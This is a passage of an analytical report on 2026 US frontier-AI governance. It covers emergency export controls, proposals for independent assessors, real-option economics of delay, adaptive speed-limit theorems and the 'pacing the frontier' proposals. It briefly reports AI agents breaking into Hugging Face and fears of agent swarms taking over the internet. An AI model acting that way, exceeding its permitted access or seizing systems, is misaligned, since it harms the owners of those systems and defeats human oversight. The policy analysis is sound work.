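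The most common complaint was that the administration had created a licensing system without a law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as an involuntary system of advance approval, and treats the cases of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. This overstates the legal position, because a developer that launches without approval breaks no known rule. In practice, though, a developer that ignored a request after June risked receiving a letter that could force its main product off the market the same evening. It is fair to call this de facto licensing, at least for companies as exposed as OpenAI and Anthropic, but it does not constrain foreign developers that publish open weights.

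In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) judged the June letter by four principles. People should be able to know the rules and adjust to them in advance, and officials should have clear authority for their actions and treat like cases alike. Frazier found that the letter did badly on all four, because Anthropic announced it before the government did, hardly anyone expected export law to apply, the government's authority was doubtful, and other companies sold models with similar abilities.

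The last of these matters most because of the administration's history with Anthropic. The Defense Department was already fighting the company in court over an attempt to label it a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export control. Amazon's warning gave officials a reason to worry, so this history doesn't prove that they acted out of spite, but published standards would have let outsiders tell whether they did. The James Madison Institute had warned in May that a government able to block a company's revenue could demand concessions unrelated to safety, including limits on what a model may say.

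Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks, so they hadn't hired the experts they would need and ended up with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" (quoted in PYMNTS). This seems the most useful criticism. The National Institutes of Health also acted quickly on gene splicing in the 1970s, but it had scientists to consult and published its rules. Before the emergency began in 2026, the government had revoked its reporting order, removed the head of its testing centre and given up its rule on model parameters, and its speed in June partly made up for the time it had wasted.

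RANE, a risk-analysis firm, warned instead that the restrictions could weaken American leadership by slowing innovation and helping Chinese companies develop and sell competing models. The delays were too short to have much of either effect. Both companies released stronger models in the autumn, and the best Chinese open-weight model was still about three months behind in December.

Lost trust is a more serious harm, and harder to measure. A German manufacturer that builds its software on an American model now knows that it can lose access on a Friday evening without explanation. It may keep a Chinese open-weight model as a backup, which no government can switch off. The restrictions on Anthropic's foreign employees could also have done lasting damage if they had continued, because American laboratories depend heavily on researchers from abroad.

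### Proposals for a better process

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes fixing the order rather than replacing it. It objects mainly that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. If the standard is poor or the NSA misreads a result, nobody outside the agency has both the access and the expertise to notice.

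The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint separate assessors from among the federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres do long-term technical work for the government under contracts that restrict outside work. They already have secure buildings and staff who know the subject, and they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they approve cloud services for government use after an outside body has checked them.

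The federation admits that another step would take time, and a 30-day review has little to spare. The assessors could save time by running their tests at the same time as the NSA, which would also show whether the two teams reach the same result. However, they would not be fully independent, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint and pay them. They could probably correct a technical error fairly easily, but it would be harder to contradict a conclusion that the department badly wanted. Sending their findings to a congressional committee as well would give them some protection.

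The second proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A company might qualify because it runs a power grid or maintains software that millions of people use. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. Such favouritism would still be possible with published criteria, but a rejected applicant could point to them. Publishing them would also reveal almost nothing that needs to stay secret, because they describe the partners and not the benchmark.

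Neither proposal would have changed what happened on 12 June, because the government acted under export law rather than the order. Rozenshtein and the Center for American Progress both think Congress should address such cases. The centre wants a law that lets a president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Members of Congress have introduced two early attempts at legislation, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

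A time limit would be the most valuable part of such a law, because it would let officials act on an alarming report before they could verify it, then require them to verify it. If emergency orders in 2026 had expired after two weeks, the Commerce Department could still have stopped access to Fable 5 on the evening of Amazon's warning, but it would have had to justify keeping the model offline for the last five days.

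## Waiting for evidence or slowing development

An emergency order gives officials a few weeks to check an alarming report. Economists have a general theory of when a delay does more good than harm. Some people use it to argue that governments should postpone AI rules, and others use it to argue that companies should slow AI development.

### The value of keeping options open

In finance, a real option is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later. A mining company that owns an undeveloped copper deposit can wait to see how the price of copper changes before building a mine. Waiting delays its profit but may save it from building an unprofitable mine. The option is worth more when the price is hard to predict and when the company couldn't get its money back after building the mine.

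Rinehart (2025) argues in *The Value of Waiting* that a regulator can act now or keep its authority in reserve until it knows more, and that a hasty law gives up some of that flexibility. He thinks a widening gap between technology and law is often a reason to wait and see where problems arise. Waiting wouldn't leave AI unregulated, he argues, because by his count more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents bear on it, and consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts also apply.

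In 2024 the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman used similar reasoning to support slower adoption of the technology itself. In their model, companies in many industries decide when to switch to a more productive but possibly dangerous technology. Society learns about the danger over time, regardless of what anyone does. If the danger is real, some industries that have already switched can't switch back. Switching early therefore gives up the option to wait and learn more first. Gan summarises the result as showing that gradual adoption is best.

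They also found that faster technological progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, if the possible harm grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. Waiting a year gives up only that year's benefits, but an industry that cannot stop using a dangerous technology does more damage each year as the technology becomes more powerful.

Rinehart, like Acemoglu and Lensman, advises against taking an irreversible step before the evidence is in, but they disagree about which step is irreversible. Rinehart worries about laws that are hard to correct, while Acemoglu and Lensman worry about technology that society can't withdraw. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model the companies wait, whereas companies go on deploying AI while a legislature waits, so Rinehart's argument works only if society can repair most of the harm that happens in the meantime.

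Neither assumption fits every use of AI. If a chatbot misleads a customer about a refund, a court can order compensation, so it makes sense to see how common the problem is before writing a law. But developers can't recall an open-weight model after release, even if it helps people make a pathogen. Rinehart says that for existential risks, detection is more important than prevention. That could work if officials detected a dangerous ability before anyone used it. But they would first need access to the models, and a government that had postponed its AI laws might have no right to that access.

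### A two-period example

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on what happens during the wait. Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case it yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous and that any deployment causes a permanent loss of 150.

Deploying now has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 18 − 15 = 3. If society waits one period and learns whether the technology is safe, it deploys the technology only if it is safe and gets one period's benefit, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

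If society learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same risk with only one period of benefits left. Deploying then would be worth 9 − 15 = −6, so it is better never to deploy, and waiting is worth 0. If a rival deploys anyway and causes the same loss, a society that waits still gets the benefit of 9 but also bears the expected loss of 15, so waiting is worth −6.

| What happens during the wait | Deploy now | Wait one period |
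|---|---|---|
| Society learns the truth | 3 | 9 |
| Society learns nothing | 3 | 0 |
| Society learns the truth, but a rival deploys anyway | 3 | −6 |
| Society learns the truth, and the possible loss is only 50 | 13 | 9 |

The last row is close to the situation Rinehart has in mind, where mistakes cause large but bearable losses and it is better to start and correct them later. If the other numbers stay the same, the possible loss must be more than 90 for waiting to learn the truth to be better than deploying.

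Waiting can be the better choice even when it might not succeed. With a loss of 150, it is better if the chance of learning the truth is above one third. If learning is certain, it is better if the chance that a rival deploys is below 40%. The example can also include Rinehart's worry about bad laws, if we assume that a one-period ban might become permanent even though the technology proved safe. The ban would still be better than deploying at once unless the chance of this was above two thirds.

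The probability of danger matters just as much. If it were 1% instead of 10%, deploying now would be worth 18.3 and waiting 9.9. The two choices are equally good at 6.25%. Experts don't agree even roughly on such probabilities for AI. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a study of forecasts of extreme AI risks in which the 25th and 75th percentiles differed by a factor of about 100. People at opposite ends of that range could accept every other number in the example and still disagree about whether to wait.

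### Adaptive speed limits

Society can also start with a small trial. Suppose a trial at a tenth of full scale yields a tenth of the benefit, causes a tenth of the loss if the technology is dangerous, and reveals whether it is dangerous. The trial is worth 0.9 × (1 + 10) − 0.1 × 15 = 8.4. That is nearly as good as waiting if waiting would also reveal the danger, and much better if it wouldn't. But a small trial wouldn't help if even one copy of the technology could cause the whole loss, as a leaked model might.

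*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines two ways of finding out about a technology. Society can learn by doing, which means using or developing the technology further and risking irreversible harm, or learn by waiting, which delays the benefits. Earlier economic models mostly included only one of these, and this affected their conclusions. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns by waiting and should adopt gradually. In work by the economist Joshua Gans, people learn from adoption itself, which Gans says generally favours adopting faster.

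In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a company develops a technology further or deploys it more widely over time, and can't reverse this. The company knows at least as much as the regulator. It gains more than society does if the technology turns out well, or is harmed less if it turns out badly, so it tends to move too fast. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly how far the company's interests differ from society's.

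An adaptive speed limit caps the level the company may reach in each period. The company pays nothing if it stays within the cap and a prohibitive penalty if it exceeds it. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. As evidence comes in, the regulator can raise the cap quickly or leave it unchanged.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about the adaptive cap. Theorem 1 is that no policy has a better worst case for society. A policy's worst case is the outcome when what the company knows and wants would leave society worst off under that policy.

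The proof starts with the case where the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't. No policy can then do better than the regulator running the technology itself, so that is the most any policy can guarantee. Koh and Sanguanmoo then show that under the cap, any extra information the company has can't leave society worse off. The company stays below the cap only if it has seen something worrying or expects to learn more by waiting. Since the company is keener on the technology than society is, society would want to slow down in those cases too.

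Other policies can offer the same guarantee as the adaptive cap, but Theorem 2 shows that if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive cap is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later. This matters because a legislature can't bind its successors, and a company that expects a rule to change will plan for the change.

Their 2024 paper explains why a tax would be riskier than a cap. Each month without a disaster makes the company slightly more confident that its technology is safe. Under a tax, it may therefore pay and continue even when society, with the same belief about safety, would want it to stop, and in the worst case there is no limit to the damage. A cap stops the company however confident it has become.

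Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorems rest on assumptions that are hard to meet for AI. They assume that the regulator can see the technology's level in every period, knows enough about the possible benefits and harms to calculate the cap, and can impose a penalty severe enough to deter any company. They also assume a single company with no foreign rival. METR had deep access to Anthropic, yet its estimates of the company's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. A regulator with equally uncertain measurements would struggle to tell whether a company had exceeded its limit. The theorems are a good argument for a cap that changes with the evidence, but they leave open where to set it, who should set it and how to enforce it.

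They also briefly consider using time to develop defences or laws that make a dangerous technology safe. They assume this is no easier, and may be harder, when the technology is more advanced. The best rule is still an adaptive cap, but the regulator now has a second reason to keep the cap low.

### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. The letter would not slow anything by itself. OpenAI endorsed it and said the world would need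 to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter and by September wanted to start slowing down. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access, democratic countries would coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

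Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for legislation in November. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, describes its five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally.
- The government or licensed testers would test models and could block both releases and internal training.
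- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as supervisors do in banks.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

Anthropic also adopted its own measures. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on making future models more capable, though safety researchers can use it sooner. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could grow over time. Anthropic postponed the first main stage of training its next model from November until at least January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

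*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes a cap on the share of computing power that companies use to make AI models more capable. Companies would first report how they divide their computing power, and independent auditors would check the figures. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself extremely fast, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to make AI safe, and would use it to set up a more lasting arrangement.

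One possible way to slow development is Plan A, a scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In this scenario, the world delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public, which lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Countries deter one another from cheating by threatening to destroy computing hardware.

| Proposal | What it slows | Who verifies it | What the time is for |
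|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | Building the tools for a later slowdown |
| Amodei's outline for a law | Use of new models in AI research, and any training or release that fails a test | The government, licensed testers and evaluators inside companies | Safety research and public debate |
| Anthropic's own measures | The same research use for 14 days, its next training run and general releases | Mostly Anthropic, with some outside evaluators inside the company | Security, alignment and better filters |
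| 15% compute cap | Research on more capable models | Independent auditors | Agreeing on a more lasting arrangement |
| Plan A | Superintelligence, until 2040 | Countries that join an international agreement | Making superintelligence safe |

The proposed waiting period would probably cause less delay than it appears to. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) simulates the policy using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. In this simulation, waiting 60 days after each new AI model delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and waiting 14 days delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

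Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would add about a third of a year on this estimate, so most of the delay would have to come from other parts of his plan, such as the power to block training. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models follow once self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total only 12 weeks.

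### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that in September Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. The heads of several rival companies quickly welcomed the September essay, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

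Some of Amodei's rules would favour the leading company more than others would. A waiting period hurts the company with the best new model most, because a company that is catching up loses less by using its old one. Mandatory tests and capability thresholds could help the leader, since a company with a large safety staff would comply more easily. Rules that apply only near the frontier exempt small companies but could discourage medium-sized ones from getting that far.

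Amodei also wants the states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he says that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his passage on lawsuits with approval. A company trying to write itself an easy law would usually ask for the opposite on both points. Rinehart's less sinister explanation is that companies support regulation because clear rules reduce their legal uncertainty.

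But good motives would not make Anthropic a suitable regulator. Karpf's objection is weaker against a law that lets officials set the length of the wait and choose the evaluators than against Anthropic's own measures. Amodei calls these measures experiments, and the company can end them whenever it likes.

### Foreign rivals and lost benefits

Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A 126-day delay would be shorter than such a lead, but a year's delay could erase it. Both delays would be longer than the 93 days by which China's best open-weight model trailed in December. Plan A requires China's participation.

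In the two-period example, a society that waits while its rival deploys gets the worst result in the table. But the example assumes that the rival moves at the same speed whatever anyone else does. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. This is plausible for companies that imitate American models. But nobody outside China knows how much of its progress depends on imitation, so a government shouldn't count on this effect to preserve its lead.

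Amodei and the AI Futures Project draw different conclusions from the short American lead in AI. Amodei opposes a pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he wants tighter export controls to protect the lead while companies slow down. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, far longer than any lead would last. He would negotiate with China and pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States is serious. If China refused, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they had to.

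Lifland's pause is risky because if China kept going, the United States would lose part of its lead and learn only that China was unwilling to stop. Amodei's plan risks less at the start, but it may provide too little time.

Slowing down also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei takes this delay seriously because his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, even a one-year delay would mean that many people die of diseases AI could have cured.

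The downside of a rule depends on which activity it slows. If a rule makes a company wait before using a model in AI research, hospitals can still use that model, but better models will be delayed. A cap on the computing a company uses to make models more capable could even help today's customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts that share of its computing from 64% to 19%, and the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. But those customers would wait longer for better models.

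A company can get computing power for safety research by taking it from work on stronger models or from the service it gives customers. In Gan's model, customers lose less under the first option if work on stronger models uses more than about 64% of the company's computing. The 2026 accounts of one frontier company suggest that at least 73% of its spending on computing went to something other than serving paying customers. This supports a cap on research on stronger models, although some of that 73% may have gone to other uses.

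Slowing development also adds risk. Gan distinguishes the danger of each step up in capability from the danger of each month spent at a given level, when somebody may misuse a model or the model may act against its developer's wishes. Slower progress by itself leaves the danger of each step unchanged but lengthens the time spent at each level. It therefore makes people safer only if what they learn in the extra time reduces risk by more than the longer exposure increases it.

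### Unused time and hidden progress

In the example, waiting is worth less than deploying if nobody learns anything from the wait. Amodei criticises the pause that many public figures called for in 2023 on these grounds. He thinks developers could have learned little from the models of that time, because those models couldn't act on their own or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way. Koh and Sanguanmoo also think the call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, since stronger models did no significant harm in the following years and people learned a great deal from them. Researchers can now study real misbehaviour in today's agents.

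A waiting period may give researchers more to study, but a company could still spend it preparing its next product. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, which is better evidence of safety work than a promise would be. In Gan's model, a company should do proportionally more safety research early, because knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage.

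Governments would also have to use the time. Even 90 days is too short to build another test like Zero Energy, and most major laws take more than a year to pass. If legislators began drafting only when the delay started, they could easily run out of time, so the July letter's request for the tools in advance was right.

A slowdown could also lead companies to hide their progress. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a company could evade almost any limit on AI research, even one that doesn't mention computing, by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody monitors. For example, it could claim to be keeping a new model out of research for 60 days while the model ran experiments in a data centre that the evaluators never saw. Lifland therefore wants all of a company's computing audited before any limit takes effect.

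Audits of this kind would be easier to conduct at the largest companies than across every relevant computer. Auditors would also have to judge which experiments counted as safety research, and companies would have an incentive to give that label to as much of their work as possible. Evaluators inside a company could help by asking researchers what an experiment was for.

A pause in releases hides progress even if everyone complies with it. While Anthropic holds back its new frontier models, attackers can't use them, but outside researchers can't examine them either. If the company kept improving its models during a long pause, the public would see no new ones for months and might conclude that AI had stalled.
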